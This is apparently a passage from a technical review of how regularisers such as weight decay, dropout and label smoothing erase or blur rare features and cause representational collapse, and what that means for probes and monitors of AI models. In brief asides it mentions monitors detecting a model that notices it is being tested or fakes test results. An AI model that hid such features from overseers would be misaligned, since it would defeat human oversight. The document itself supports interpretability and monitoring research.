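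An L2 penalty has a similar effect when several neurons already carry the same signal. If a later unit reads the signal from one neuron with a weight of 1, the penalty is 1. If it reads from two such neurons with a weight of ½ each, the penalty is only ½. But this varies by network. In the toy model, the L2 penalty depends only on the length of each direction, so it is the same whether a feature occupies one neuron or all of them.

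A feature that has spread across neurons in this way is still in the network. It is harder to find by inspecting neurons one at a time, but a linear probe can find it by adding up the contributions of all the neurons. Developers also normally turn dropout off after training, which removes the noise it adds.

The spreading might still leave less room for other features. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tested this by estimating how many features a layer uses. They train an SAE on the layer and calculate pᵢ, the share of the SAE's total activation that comes from latent i. The number of *effective features* is then

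F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

In toy models, where the true amount of superposition is known, estimates based on this measure had a correlation of 0.94 with it. When Bereska and colleagues trained networks with dropout, the number of effective features fell. They suggest that dropout acts like a limit on the network's capacity, and contrast this with an earlier account that dropout makes neurons more polysemantic by forcing redundancy. The two accounts may be compatible, because if every feature uses more neurons, each neuron takes part in more features but the layer has room for fewer features in total.

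A lower F could mean that dropout erased some features, or only that some became weaker relative to the rest. For example, four latents with equal shares of the activation give F = 4. If one has 70% and the others have 10% each, F is only 2.6, although all four are still in use. The SAE also tends to miss rare features, so F tends to miss them too.

### Weight decay and grokking

In some tasks, weight decay helps create features that researchers can read. The best-known case is *grokking*, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later begins to get new examples right. A standard task for studying grokking is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. With a modulus of 113, for example, 100 + 20 = 7.

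*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) reverse-engineers small transformers trained on modular addition. The networks solve the task with sines and cosines at a few frequencies, known as a Fourier representation. The paper's measures show gradual progress towards this algorithm well before performance on new examples suddenly improves, which is known as grokking. Grokking took much longer with less weight decay, and did not happen without weight decay or another regulariser.

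A common explanation is that memorising many separate answers takes larger weights than computing them with one algorithm, so weight decay gradually favours the algorithm. *Omnigrok* (2022) uses this kind of reasoning to predict that the time to generalise is inversely proportional to the decay rate, so halving the decay would double the wait. In practice, networks with very low decay generalised sooner than predicted, and very high decay appeared to disrupt training.

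*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026), a study of two-layer networks, finds that weight decay acts as a threshold for the Fourier structure to form. But *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes later reports of grokking without weight decay, and of grokking in simpler models such as linear regression.

Bereska and colleagues found that the number of effective features dropped sharply when the network began to generalise. This is consistent with the network replacing many memorised answers with a few general features. The change helps anyone who wants to know how the network adds, but an auditor checking whether a model had memorised someone's medical record might need the features that weight decay weakened.

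### Penalising class-selective units

Leavitt and Morcos tested a penalty aimed directly at readable neurons. Researchers often label a unit in an image classifier by the class of image that activates it most. In Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, the measure of how far a unit singles out one class is

(μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂),

where μ₁ is the unit's average activation for its favourite class and μ₂ its average for all the others. A unit that averages 3 for dogs and 1 for everything else scores 0.5. Leavitt and Morcos added the average score of all units to the loss, so that training would reduce it.

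The networks lost little or no accuracy when a penalty made their units less selective. In ResNet18, a network with skip connections, the average selectivity score fell from 0.35 to 0.22 and accuracy rose from 51.6% to 53.6%. When the score was cut to 0.12, accuracy was about the same as without the penalty. In ResNet20, trained on an easier set of images, the score fell by a factor of about 20 and accuracy fell by about 2%. A third network, similar to VGG16, lost about 1% in accuracy when its score fell by a factor of ten.

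The networks still identified the images about as accurately, so the low score does not mean that they stopped representing the classes. A unit's score can also fall without any loss of information. For example, adding 8 to every activation of the unit above changes its averages to 11 and 9 and lowers its score to 0.1, but a probe could read the unit just as well. Leavitt and Morcos acknowledge that a unit with a low score may hold some information about many classes.

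They ruled out the simplest way selectivity could be hidden, which is a rotation that moves it from single units to combinations of units. They searched each layer for the most selective combinations, and even these became less selective as the penalty increased, except in the last two convolutional layers. They also compared networks using a measure that ignores rotation, stretching and constant shifts. At all but the weakest penalty in ResNet18, the penalised networks differed more from unpenalised ones than from one another. Training had therefore changed the representation itself. Someone looking for a "dog" unit would have found much less, although the network could still recognise dogs.

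Reversing the penalty, so that it made units more selective, reduced accuracy even at the weakest setting. At a much stronger setting, ResNet18's accuracy fell to about 25%. Making individual units easier to label can therefore reduce accuracy, at least in image classifiers.

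## Do the small-model results hold in large language models?

Stronger weight decay seems to make common features easier to read in language models, as it does in small models. The more worrying small-model result is that weight decay removes rare features first, but no one has tested this on a language model's internal features. The closest evidence is that language models trained with strong weight decay predict rare words less confidently but almost as accurately.

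### A direct test with common features

Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, trained language models from scratch with different amounts of weight decay and kept the other settings the same. A model's plasticity is how well it learns new tasks in later training. The models used the Llama-2 and OLMo-2 designs and had 0.5 billion to 4 billion parameters. Most were trained on 20 tokens of text per parameter, the usual ratio for getting the best model from a fixed amount of computation, and one group was trained on 140.

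Developers usually set weight decay to 0.1. The table shows which tested settings gave the best predictions of new text after this first stage of training, and which gave the best average results after further training on reasoning problems.

| Model | Tokens per parameter | Total training tokens | Best decay for predicting text | Best decay after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 0.5B | 20 | 10 billion | 0.5 | 1.0 |
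| Llama-2 1B | 20 | 20 billion | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2 4B | 20 | 80 billion | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 20 | 30 billion | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 140 | 210 billion | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Han and colleagues then trained linear probes on the last token's representation at each layer, some to classify film reviews as positive or negative and others to sort news articles into four topics. In all five groups, probes tended to be more accurate at every layer when the model had been trained with stronger weight decay. There were small exceptions, and the paper plots the accuracies without tabulating them, so the size of the effect is less clear than its direction.

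The models in each group differed only in weight decay, so weight decay caused the improvement, but it is less clear how. The probes may have improved because the models did, since in four of the five groups a weight decay above 0.1 also improved text prediction. That can't be the whole explanation, because the long OLMo-2 runs predicted text best at 0.1 and their probes still improved with more decay. Another possible explanation, based on the toy model of superposition, is that weight decay leaves fewer features to interfere with the ones being read. This is a guess, because Han and colleagues did not measure interference.

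Sentiment and news topic are both common features in training text. In the toy model, common features survive weight decay and become clearer. The probes would therefore have improved even if weight decay had also been erasing rare features.

Another of the paper's measurements suggests that stronger weight decay does make the model lose some rare information. In the OLMo-2 models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the gap between the loss on new text and the loss on training text shrank steadily as weight decay rose, which means the models had kept fewer of the rare details specific to their training text. Han and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that weight decay makes models forget individual benchmark questions, which are also rare.

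Strong weight decay also has drawbacks that limit its use. In the long OLMo-2 runs, raising it from 0.1 to 1.0 lowered average accuracy on five general benchmarks from 61% to 56%, measured before any further training. *Training Language Models That Can Continue to Learn*, a plain-language summary of the work by Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), leaves open how the benefit for later learning scales to much larger models.

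### Rare words

Pinto, Galanti and Balestriero (2024), in *The Fair Language Model Paradox*, come closest to testing the prediction about rare features. They trained models of 270 million to 3 billion parameters on film reviews and compared two averages of the training loss. The ordinary average counts every token in the text equally, so common words dominate it, while the balanced average gives each token in the vocabulary the same weight, so a word that occurs twice counts as much as "the".

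| Weight decay | Ordinary loss | Balanced loss | Per-token accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.051 | 0.066 | 98.80% |
| 0.1 | 0.052 | 0.070 | 98.78% |
| 0.3 | 0.054 | 0.078 | 98.78% |
| 0.5 | 0.056 | 0.090 | 98.76% |
| 1.0 | 0.068 | 0.163 | 98.71% |

The balanced loss more than doubled, while the ordinary loss, which developers watch, rose by only 0.017. The toy model predicts this pattern, in which the loss on rare items rises but the average barely changes.

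Accuracy, however, fell by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The models still ranked the right token first almost every time, but with less confidence. A balanced loss of 0.066 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 94%, and a loss of 0.163 means about 85%. In the terms used for monitors, the rare words had become fainter but were far from erased.

The experiment also differs from ordinary pretraining in how often it repeated the data. Each model trained for 10,000 steps on 64 reviews at a time, so it went through the 25,000 reviews about 26 times. Losses this low are possible only because the models had largely memorised the text. Weight decay may have weakened their memory of where rare words occurred in those reviews without changing how they represented the words. Pinto and colleagues measured the models' predictions but did not probe their internal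 features.

Rare tokens can also lose probability without any weight decay. Most language models use Adam or a similar optimiser, which keeps the same kind of running estimate of gradient size as the toy model's optimiser. A rare token's score gets a small push down on most steps and a large push up when the token occurs. The large push immediately raises the estimate, so the optimiser scales down the update that should restore the token's probability. Kar (2026), in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*, calculates the effect in a simplified model where the token appears at regular intervals. If the interval equals the optimiser's memory (the number of steps over which it averages), the predicted probability settles at 77% of the token's true frequency. If the interval is ten times as long, it settles at 3%.

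This matters more when batches are small. Han and colleagues' optimiser had a memory of 20 steps, and each step of their Llama-2 1B runs used about a million tokens. By Kar's formula, the bias in those runs should become large only for tokens rarer than about one in 21 million. With a batch of 4,096 tokens, it would affect tokens rarer than one in 82,000. Small experiments use small batches, so researchers running them could easily mistake an effect of the optimiser for an effect of weight decay.

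### Superposition in the output head

In the toy model, a weight decay of 0.1 removed nearly all superposition, but real language models still appear to have plenty of it. Liu and colleagues examined the output heads of models from the OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia families, with 70 million to 72 billion parameters. The output head is the matrix that turns a model's final representation into a score for every token in its vocabulary.

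Each row of this matrix is a direction for one token. There are tens of thousands of tokens and at most several thousand dimensions, so the directions have to overlap unless the model shrinks most of them to zero. No row had a length of zero. Liu and colleagues conclude that these models are in strong superposition, and note that the models reached it without the negative weight decay that the toy model needed.

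They also measured the overlaps. For a representation with m dimensions, the squared overlap between two tokens' directions averaged roughly 1/m. At 4,096 dimensions, that is a typical overlap of 1/64, so a reading along one token's direction picks up less than 2% of another token's signal. Finally, they fitted the models' losses on four collections of text with the formula

loss = C / m^α + constant,

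where the constant depends on the text and the model family. The toy model predicts an exponent α near 1 when a layer represents all its features in overlapping directions and the features' frequencies are not too unequal. The fitted value was 0.91 ± 0.04.

The match is suggestive, but each part of the evidence has another possible explanation. Directions scattered at random would also have squared overlaps of about 1/m, so this figure doesn't show that training arranged them to limit interference. The exponent describes the loss of the whole model, including transformer layers that the toy model lacks. Shi and colleagues note that the measurements support one interpretation of the output head but do not establish what drives the loss in the rest of the network.

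A non-zero row is also weaker evidence than it looks. In the toy model, a feature whose row is zero produces an output of zero, which is correct most of the time. In a language model, a score of zero can still give a token too much probability, because its probability also depends on the other tokens' scores. Giving even an unimportant token a direction that points away from the others can therefore reduce the training loss, as Liu and colleagues suggest. Some of the long rows may exist mainly to stop the model from predicting those tokens.

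The larger objection is that tokens are a poor stand-in for the features monitors need. The architecture gives every token a row in the head, but it doesn't reserve a direction for a feature like "this request looks like a test". Inner layers could have much more or much less superposition than the head. Cammarata's preliminary audits suggest that most neurons in one large model have a single main function. The audits examined individual neurons, so they don't directly contradict the findings about the head. The head measurements do show that ordinary training need not reduce the number of directions to the number of dimensions.

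### Low-rank attention

The mechanism that erases features in the toy model has a close counterpart in attention layers. An attention head multiplies its weight matrices in pairs. The query and key matrices determine which tokens the head draws on, and the value and projection matrices determine what it copies from them. *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald, 2024) shows that weight decay unexpectedly lowers the rank of these products.

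Suppose two weights a and b affect the output only through their product, w = ab. An L2 penalty adds (λ/2)(a² + b²) to the loss. For a given positive w, this is smallest when a and b both equal √w, where it equals λw. The L2 penalty on the two weights therefore acts as a penalty proportional to their product. Penalties of this form set small values to exactly zero, as the L1 penalty in a sparse autoencoder does.

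When two matrices are multiplied together, the penalty acts in the same way on each singular value of their product. These values are the strengths of the product's separate input-to-output associations. Kobayashi and colleagues solve the case of a two-layer linear network with standardised inputs, squared error and enough hidden units. The penalty reduces an association's strength from s to max(s − λ, 0). If a single matrix replaced the two layers, the strength would instead fall to s/(1 + λ), which never reaches zero.

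| Strength without penalty | Two matrices, λ = 0.4 | One matrix, λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.71 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.43 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.14 |

The toy model of superposition erases features for the same reason. It uses one matrix both to store a feature and to read it back. A rare feature usually contributes only a weak association, so it would be among the first erased.

A matrix's rank is the number of its non-zero singular values. Kobayashi and colleagues trained language models of 125 million parameters and counted how many singular values made up 95% of the total. This number fell as weight decay rose, and was noticeably lower at 0.1 than without decay. Performance hardly changed. With weight decay at 0.1 in the other layers, perplexity was 11.72 with no decay in the attention layers, 11.67 with decay of 0.1 and 11.70 with decay of 0.25. The published model Llama 2 7B also has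 the balance between paired matrices that the theory predicts.

Han and colleagues repeated the measurement in their larger models and found a weaker effect. At the default of 0.1, the attention matrices of OLMo-2 1B, trained on 20 tokens per parameter, had nearly full rank. At 1.0, the rank of the query–key product fell by about half, while the value–projection product stayed close to full rank. This is fairly reassuring for monitoring, since the value–projection product limits what information a head can carry. But a head with fewer query–key patterns might still miss a rare cue. In the Llama-2 models, the value–projection rank collapsed at settings above 1.0, but performance also dropped sharply, so developers would notice.

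A lower rank does not show which associations disappeared, and neither study traced the loss to particular features.

### Why a language model may behave differently

Small design changes can reverse a result, as the choice between tanh and ReLU did in the dispute over compression. Large language models differ from the small models in several ways, and each difference weakens a different conclusion.

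Transformers use normalisation, which repeatedly rescales their representations to a standard size. If all the weights that produce a representation shrink by half, the rescaling cancels the change, but a training update of the same size now turns the weights about twice as far. For example, an update of length 0.01 can turn a weight vector of length 1 by about 0.6 degrees and one of length 0.5 by about 1.1 degrees. Because weight decay shrinks the weights, it partly sets the effective learning rate, meaning how far each step turns them.

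This undermines the toy model's exact cut-off for how rare a feature can be and still survive, because the calculation assumes that smaller weights produce a smaller output. Features could still disappear in the same order, since rescaling a whole representation doesn't strengthen its rare features relative to its common ones. The probe results are also harder to interpret, because the probes may have improved due to a better effective learning rate. Han and colleagues repeated their further-training experiments on models pretrained at three learning rates, and more decay helped at each, but they didn't check the probes this way.

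Developers often train a language model on each piece of text only once, whereas networks that grok see the same small set of examples many times. A single pass gives the model less opportunity to memorise, so there is less reason to expect weight decay to replace memorised answers with readable general features. The toy model of superposition also drew new data at every step, so single-pass training is no reason to doubt that its results hold in language models.

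**The total amount of decay.** The same weight decay setting can produce very different amounts of total decay in different runs, because each step shrinks the weights by a fraction equal to the setting times the learning rate. The table gives rough figures for how much of a weight would remain at the end of training if only weight decay acted on it, assuming the learning rate follows the published schedules.

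| Training run | Steps | Peak learning rate | Left at a setting of 0.1 | Left at a setting of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 1B (Han and colleagues) | 19,000 | 0.0002 | 81% | 12% |
| Toy model with 1,000 features (Liu and colleagues) | 20,000 | 0.01 | less than 0.01% | practically nothing |

A weight decay of 0.1 wipes out an unused weight in the toy model but removes only a fifth of it in short runs of the language model, so the toy model's results are a poor guide to those runs. Longer runs come closer to the toy model. In the OLMo-2 runs of about 100,000 steps, the same weight decay would leave only a few per cent of an unused weight. Developers also exempt some weights from decay. OLMo-2's input embeddings, which hold the starting direction for each token, do not decay, so weight decay cannot directly erase a rare word there.

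A feature that the toy model's narrow layer leaves out is lost to later layers, but in a transformer it can still reach them through residual (skip) connections. Conclusions drawn from networks without these connections are therefore weaker evidence about transformers.

Residual connections protect features only partly. If each of 30 later layers adds as much unrelated variation as the representation had at the start, a feature's share of the variance falls to about a thirtieth of what it was. The feature becomes faint even though nothing has removed it. Residual connections also cannot preserve a feature that no layer has computed, such as the judgement that a request is a test.

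Adding a residual connection to a toy model does not necessarily make it more realistic. Shi and colleagues describe a network that seemed to compute 100 simple functions with only 50 neurons. Later work found that the residual connection and the embedding had mixed the inputs, which changed the task. Removing the mixing eliminated the network's advantage.

Researchers choose the features in a toy model, so they can list which ones are missing after training. Nobody has a complete list of a language model's features, so researchers can't directly measure what share of them survives regularisation or how often a feature must occur to survive. Probes can test only for features that someone thinks to name, and sparse autoencoders miss many rare ones.

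The toy model's features also occur independently, whereas features in language tend to occur together. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) examines autoencoders trained on real text, in which words with related meanings form clusters and the months of the year form a circle. With weight decay, this structure appeared across a wider range of layer sizes. According to the paper, this is because sharing directions among related features allows good reconstruction with smaller weights than filtering out the interference for each feature separately. A rare feature that the toy model would drop might therefore survive by sharing directions with more common related features. A monitor could then have trouble telling these features apart, for example when distinguishing a faked test result from a real one.

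A language model also has a much broader prediction target than the toy model, which gives it more reasons to keep a rare feature.

### What a valid test would need

Researchers could avoid the problem of unknown features by planting some. They might add invented facts or distinctive writing habits to the training text at known rates, such as one document in 1,000, one in 100,000 and one in a million, and make them equally hard to recognise. Only some of the planted features should help predict the text that follows, so that the experiment can separate the effect of rarity from the effect of irrelevance to the task.

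Such an experiment is feasible. At 20 tokens per parameter, OLMo-2 1B trains on 30 billion tokens, or about 30 million documents of 1,000 tokens each. A feature found in one document per million would still appear in about 30 documents. Each of Han and colleagues' runs at this size took two days on one machine with eight processors, so five weight decay settings with three random starting points each would take 30 days on the same machine.

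The researchers should keep the model design, the text and its order, the number of steps, the batch size and the optimiser's memory fixed. Holding the learning rate fixed, however, lets the effective learning rate vary with weight decay. They should therefore compare the settings twice, once at the same learning rate and once with learning rates adjusted so that each update turns the weights by about the same amount. They should also include runs without weight decay to show how well each planted feature can be learned.

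After training, the researchers would fit fresh linear and nonlinear probes at every layer. They can generate as many examples of a feature as they like for the probes, even if it is rare in the training text. They should use the same controls as in the ordered test for erased, moved and faint features, and report the share of cases caught at one false alarm per 1,000. They would also measure the loss on passages that contain each feature to see whether the model still uses it.

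If the toy model's results carry over, raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 should improve the probes for the most common planted features and worsen those for the rarest. If all the probes improve, weight decay helps monitors even with features that appear in only one document in a million, at least in models of this size. The probes might also fail only when weight decay is strong enough to ruin the model's general performance. Developers would then have abandoned the model before anyone needed to monitor it.

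## When do representations collapse, and what is lost?

Representations collapse most completely in the last layers of networks trained for a long time to classify a fixed set of examples. These layers still separate the classes, but they represent examples within a class almost identically. Collapse can affect any feature that the labels don't depend on, whether it is common or rare. Earlier layers usually keep much more detail, and general training on text does not lead to full collapse.

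### Neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained 480 image classifiers, using three network designs and seven standard image sets. They continued training long after the networks had almost stopped making mistakes on the training images. In the last layer before the output, the activations for images of the same class converged on the class average. The class averages became equally long and spread out as widely as possible. The output weights for each class lined up with that class's average, so the network ended up choosing the class with the nearest average. Papyan and colleagues call these changes together *neural collapse*. (*Model collapse* is something else, the degradation of generative models that train on their own output, as *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) explains.)

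With C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two class averages, measured from their common centre, approaches −1/(C − 1). Three classes end up 120 degrees apart and ten classes about 96 degrees apart. This layout depends only on the number of classes, so "truck" is as far from "car" as it is from "dog". Full collapse would remove the differences within each class and any sign of which classes resemble each other.

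Developers have reason to welcome collapse. During the extra training, accuracy on new images rose in 18 of the 21 combinations of design and image set, with a median gain of 0.35 percentage points. Two of the three exceptions were on ImageNet, the largest and hardest set.

### Why weight decay favours collapse

Suppose a classifier has a single "dog" class with equal numbers of poodles and beagles. Its last layer represents poodles as h + d and beagles as h − d, so d encodes the breed. For simplicity, suppose regularisation directly penalises the squared length of the activations.

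If the output weights ignore the direction of d, the breed has no effect on the loss. But the average squared length is ‖h‖² + ‖d‖², so the penalty is lowest when d is zero.

If the output weights do respond to d, one breed gets a higher "dog" score than the other. For example, the "dog" score might exceed the "cat" score by 4 for poodles and 2 for beagles. The average cross-entropy loss would then be 0.073, compared with 0.049 if the difference were 3 for both breeds. Merging the breeds lowers both the loss and the penalty, so the best solution gives them identical representations.

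Real weight decay penalises weights instead of activations. *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli, 2025) proves that even with this penalty, every solution with the lowest total loss is close to collapse in the networks studied, and that these solutions get closer to collapse as the networks get deeper.

The proof relies on residual connections, which let a network spread a task over many layers using small weights. Suppose a network has to multiply a number by about 2.72. Each of L layers can do part of the work by adding 1/L of its input to that input. The squared weights then sum to 1/L, which is 0.1 for ten layers and 0.01 for 100. A very deep network can therefore move every training example to its ideal, collapsed position while adding almost nothing to the weight penalty.

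The proof describes the best possible weights, which training may not reach. In experiments with up to 34 blocks, trained networks came closer to collapse as depth increased, but training ran for 5,000 passes through the data. For the usual transformer design, with two linear layers in each feed-forward block, the result also requires weight decay outside the output layer to weaken as the network gets deeper. The proof also assumes that each input has only one correct label. Súkeník and colleagues note that this is realistic for classifying sentiment or harmful content but not for general language training, where the same text can continue in many ways.

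### Has the breed been erased?

A probe may still be able to read a dog's breed from a collapsed classifier. Measures of neural collapse compare the variation within classes with the distance between them, so they don't show whether the difference between breeds has shrunk more than the other variation among dogs. If both have shrunk equally, a newly trained probe can read the breed as well as before, but if the breed difference has shrunk more, the breed is harder to read.

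Some image classifiers learn representations that reflect relations among classes. *Structure Before Collapse* (Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis, 2026) cites earlier experiments that found such representations both in networks trained on ordinary labels and in networks trained on deliberately coarse ones.

Standard measurements of collapse also use training images, but a monitor has to work on new inputs. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that a network's representations of test images did not collapse in the same way. It also describes several settings where more collapse on the training images went with worse performance on test images or new tasks.

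Darlow and Storkey (2019), in *What Information Does a ResNet Compress?*, studied what information a classifier loses about images it has not trained on. They trained a residual network with weight decay on small photographs from ten classes, and a second network to redraw each photograph from the classifier's activations. How accurately the second network does this gives a lower limit on how much information about the image those activations hold.

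This limit rose for the first five to ten passes through the data and then fell. By the end of training it had dropped by 67 nats in the last hidden layer, 120 nats in the layer before it and 267 nats in an earlier layer. The second network reproduced details such as the background colour when it redrew pictures from activations early in training, but with activations from the end it drew more varied pictures that still showed the right kind of object.

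Some of the information may only have become harder for the second network to decode, so these figures do not show that it was erased. The same measure also fell in a network trained to reproduce its input, for which every detail of the image is relevant. Darlow and Storkey suggest that this network's representation became easier for its own decoder to use. They used the same weight decay throughout, so the experiment cannot isolate its effect.

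### Label smoothing

*Label smoothing* is a regulariser that discourages overconfident answers. A classifier's training target is normally a probability of 100% for the correct class. With ten classes and a smoothing setting of 0.1, the target becomes 91% for the correct class and 1% for each of the others.

The smoothed targets give every wrong class the same probability. To match them exactly, the network has to score the correct class higher than every other class by the same amount, ln(91), or about 4.5. An image of a dog that looks a little like a cat must then get the same score for "cat" as for "aeroplane". Without smoothing, those scores can differ, and so show which other classes the image resembles.

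Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, plotted activations from the last hidden layer of several image classifiers. Without label smoothing, each class formed a broad cluster. In one ImageNet classifier, the activations also varied continuously between two breeds of poodle and the tench, a fish, so one could have measured how much a particular poodle resembled a tench. With label smoothing, the clusters became much tighter and this gradation almost disappeared.

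They also estimated how much a network's output revealed about which training image it had been given. They used 300 images of aeroplanes and 300 of dogs, and took the output to be the difference between the network's scores for those two classes. Identifying one image out of 600 takes 9.2 bits. Late in training with label smoothing, the estimate was slightly above 1 bit, the amount needed to identify the class.

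This loss made the larger network's outputs less useful for training a smaller one. When a digit classifier was trained with dropout, it misclassified 0.67% of test images, and a smaller network trained on its outputs misclassified 0.74%. With label smoothing instead of dropout, the larger network's error rate fell to 0.59%, but the smaller network's rose to 0.91%. The smaller network did worse because the larger one's outputs contained less information about how the digits resembled one another.

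The estimate covers only one number computed from the output, so it doesn't show that the information was lost from the hidden layers. Fedzechkina and colleagues found that a model's top scores can lack information that its activations still hold. Clusters that were tight on training images spread out on new ones, at least in a classifier with 100 classes.

Label smoothing can make some distinctions clearer. *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation* (2021) reproduced the tight clusters but found that smoothing moved similar classes further apart. Two dog breeds might therefore become easier to tell apart if each has its own label, but harder if both are labelled "dog".

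### Better accuracy, less reusable features

The widest comparison of regularisers comes from Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*. They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet eight times with each of nine objectives, some of which were alternative losses and others the standard loss with an added regulariser. They then froze each network and trained linear probes on its last hidden layer to classify images from eight other datasets.

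Class separation is one minus the ratio of the average distance between representations within a class to the average distance overall. At 0.35, two images from the same class are on average 65% as far apart as two images chosen at random. At 1, the representations of all images in a class would point in the same direction. The table shows six of the nine objectives.

| Training objective | ImageNet accuracy | Class separation | Probe accuracy, pets | Probe accuracy, cars | Cars after retraining the whole network |
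|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard cross-entropy | 77.0% | 0.35 | 92.0% | 60.3% | 91.3% |
| Label smoothing | 77.6% | 0.42 | 92.9% | 54.8% | 91.2% |
| Dropout on the last hidden layer | 77.5% | 0.46 | 92.6% | 54.7% | 91.2% |
| Extra L2 penalty on the output weights | 77.7% | 0.57 | 92.4% | 50.3% | 91.5% |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9% | 0.64 | 91.1% | 36.7% | 91.3% |
| Squared error | 77.2% | 0.85 | 84.7% | 15.3% | 91.4% |

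All three regularisers in the table improved accuracy on ImageNet and made models of car harder to tell apart. The extra L2 penalty lowered probe accuracy on cars by 10 percentage points. Pets were much less affected, probably because 25 of the 37 breeds in that collection are also ImageNet classes, so training on the labels preserved the distinctions between them.

One experiment varied only the temperature, a setting that controls how sharply the cosine softmax loss responds to differences between classes. Raising it from 0.04 to 0.08 increased class separation from 0.56 to 0.77 and reduced probe accuracy on cars from 45.1% to 25.7%. ImageNet accuracy stayed at 77.6%, so a developer who tracked only that metric would have missed the change.

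Even the worst result for cars, 15.3%, is far above the score of about 0.5% expected from guessing among the 196 car models in the dataset. This shows that the features became harder for a linear probe to detect but were not erased.

The damage was also confined to the end of the network. Networks trained with different objectives had similar representations in roughly the first two-thirds of their layers. The objective made little difference when Kornblith and colleagues retrained whole networks on the new collections, but this alone is weak evidence that the features had survived, since a network can relearn them from the new labels. The similarity of the earlier layers suggests that a monitor could avoid much of the damage by reading a layer further from the output.

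Only some kinds of regularisation increase class separation. Kornblith and colleagues found that penalties and losses that act on the final layers increased it. Data augmentation, which trains the network on randomly altered copies of its images, raised accuracy without substantially changing separation.

### Collapse without labels

Self-supervised networks learn from unlabelled data. Many are trained to give similar representations to two altered copies of the same photograph, which might differ in cropping and colour. The easiest solution is to give every image the same vector, but the vectors would then hold no information about the images.

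*Contrastive* methods prevent this by also pushing apart the representations of different photographs. Shwartz-Ziv and LeCun report that these methods can still lead to *dimensional collapse*, in which the representations occupy only some of the available dimensions. They attribute it to the alterations to the images and to regularisation that arises from training itself.

A network trained with a contrastive objective can also fail to learn features that are unnecessary for the training task. Picking the matching photograph out of 256 takes only 8 bits of information. If colour and texture already supply those 8 bits, representing shape as well helps little. Researchers call this *feature suppression*. It resembles Hermann and Lampinen's result, in which a classifier relied on colour when colour and shape were equally informative.

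Some contrastive methods use labels and treat any two images of the same class as a matching pair. Their objective directly rewards *class collapse*, in which the network represents all dogs alike, so the differences between breeds can disappear even if no penalty acts on the weights.

Other methods use a regulariser to prevent collapse. One of them, VICReg, takes its name from variance, invariance and covariance. Let Z and Z′ hold the representations of two views of N images, each with K numbers, and let C be the covariance matrix of those numbers across images. With its weights renamed for clarity, the loss that Shwartz-Ziv and LeCun give is

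L = (1/K) Σₖ [ α max(0, γ − √(Cₖₖ + ε)) + β Σⱼ≠ₖ Cₖⱼ² ] + μ ‖Z − Z′‖² / N.

The first term penalises any number whose standard deviation across images is below a target γ (ε is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable). The second penalises numbers that vary together, and the last penalises differences between the two views. The table shows the first two penalties for a representation of two numbers, with α, β and γ set to 1 and ε ignored.

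| Representation | Variance penalty | Covariance penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The same vector for every image | 1 | 0 |
| Second number always copies the first | 0 | 1 |
| Two uncorrelated numbers, each with standard deviation 1 | 0 | 0 |

The first row shows complete collapse and the second shows dimensional collapse. Only the representation in the third row avoids both penalties, so regularisation can preserve variation as well as remove it.

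However, VICReg doesn't control which features provide the variation. If the two views have randomly altered colours, the last term still rewards the network for ignoring colour, and the network's dimensions can vary with other properties that the views share. An overseer who needed information about colour would have to stop altering the colours or add an objective that rewards the network for keeping that information.

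### Why language models do not fully collapse

General language training is also a kind of classification, with the next token as the class, but it meets few of the usual conditions for neural collapse. Wu and Papyan (*Linguistic Collapse*, 2024) trained small language models on simple children's stories containing 29,233 distinct tokens. The models had at most 1,024 dimensions, too few to place that many class averages at equal angles. Some tokens were far more common than others, and similar passages were often followed by different tokens. For example, over half the training sequences began with "Once upon a time", but only three-quarters of those had a comma next.

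None of the models fully collapsed, but they moved closer to collapse as they got larger or trained for longer, and more so with a weight decay of 0.1 than with 0.0005. However, Wu and Papyan's measure of variation depends on the overall size of the activations. Doubling every activation would reduce the measure to a quarter without changing the relative positions. The average activation vector for each token got longer in wider and longer-trained models, so some of the apparent collapse may only reflect larger activations.

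*Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (Abrahao, 2026) avoids this problem by measuring shares of the total variance. Abrahao examined the second-to-last layer of 14 language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, grouping representations by the token that came next. Full collapse would leave no variance within these groups. In 13 of the models, within-group variance made up 79% to 91% of the total. In the other, GPT-2 XL, it made up 69%, and the group averages lie unusually close to a single line. The share showed no consistent trend with model size, so there is little evidence that larger models are closer to collapse.

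Abrahao also proves that some variation has to remain. Suppose a model has to choose between two words, such as "he" and "she", and the context helps it choose. Let q be the average probability of the first word, I the information in nats that the representation gives about the choice, and R an upper limit on the distance between the two words' output weights. The variance D of the representations then satisfies

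D ≥ 16 q(1 − q) I / R².

If q is ½, I is 0.5 and R is 2, the variance must be at least 0.5. The variance can be zero only if I is zero, in which case the model's odds of "he" versus "she" would be the same in every context. If weight decay halves R and the model still uses the same amount of information, the minimum variance quadruples.

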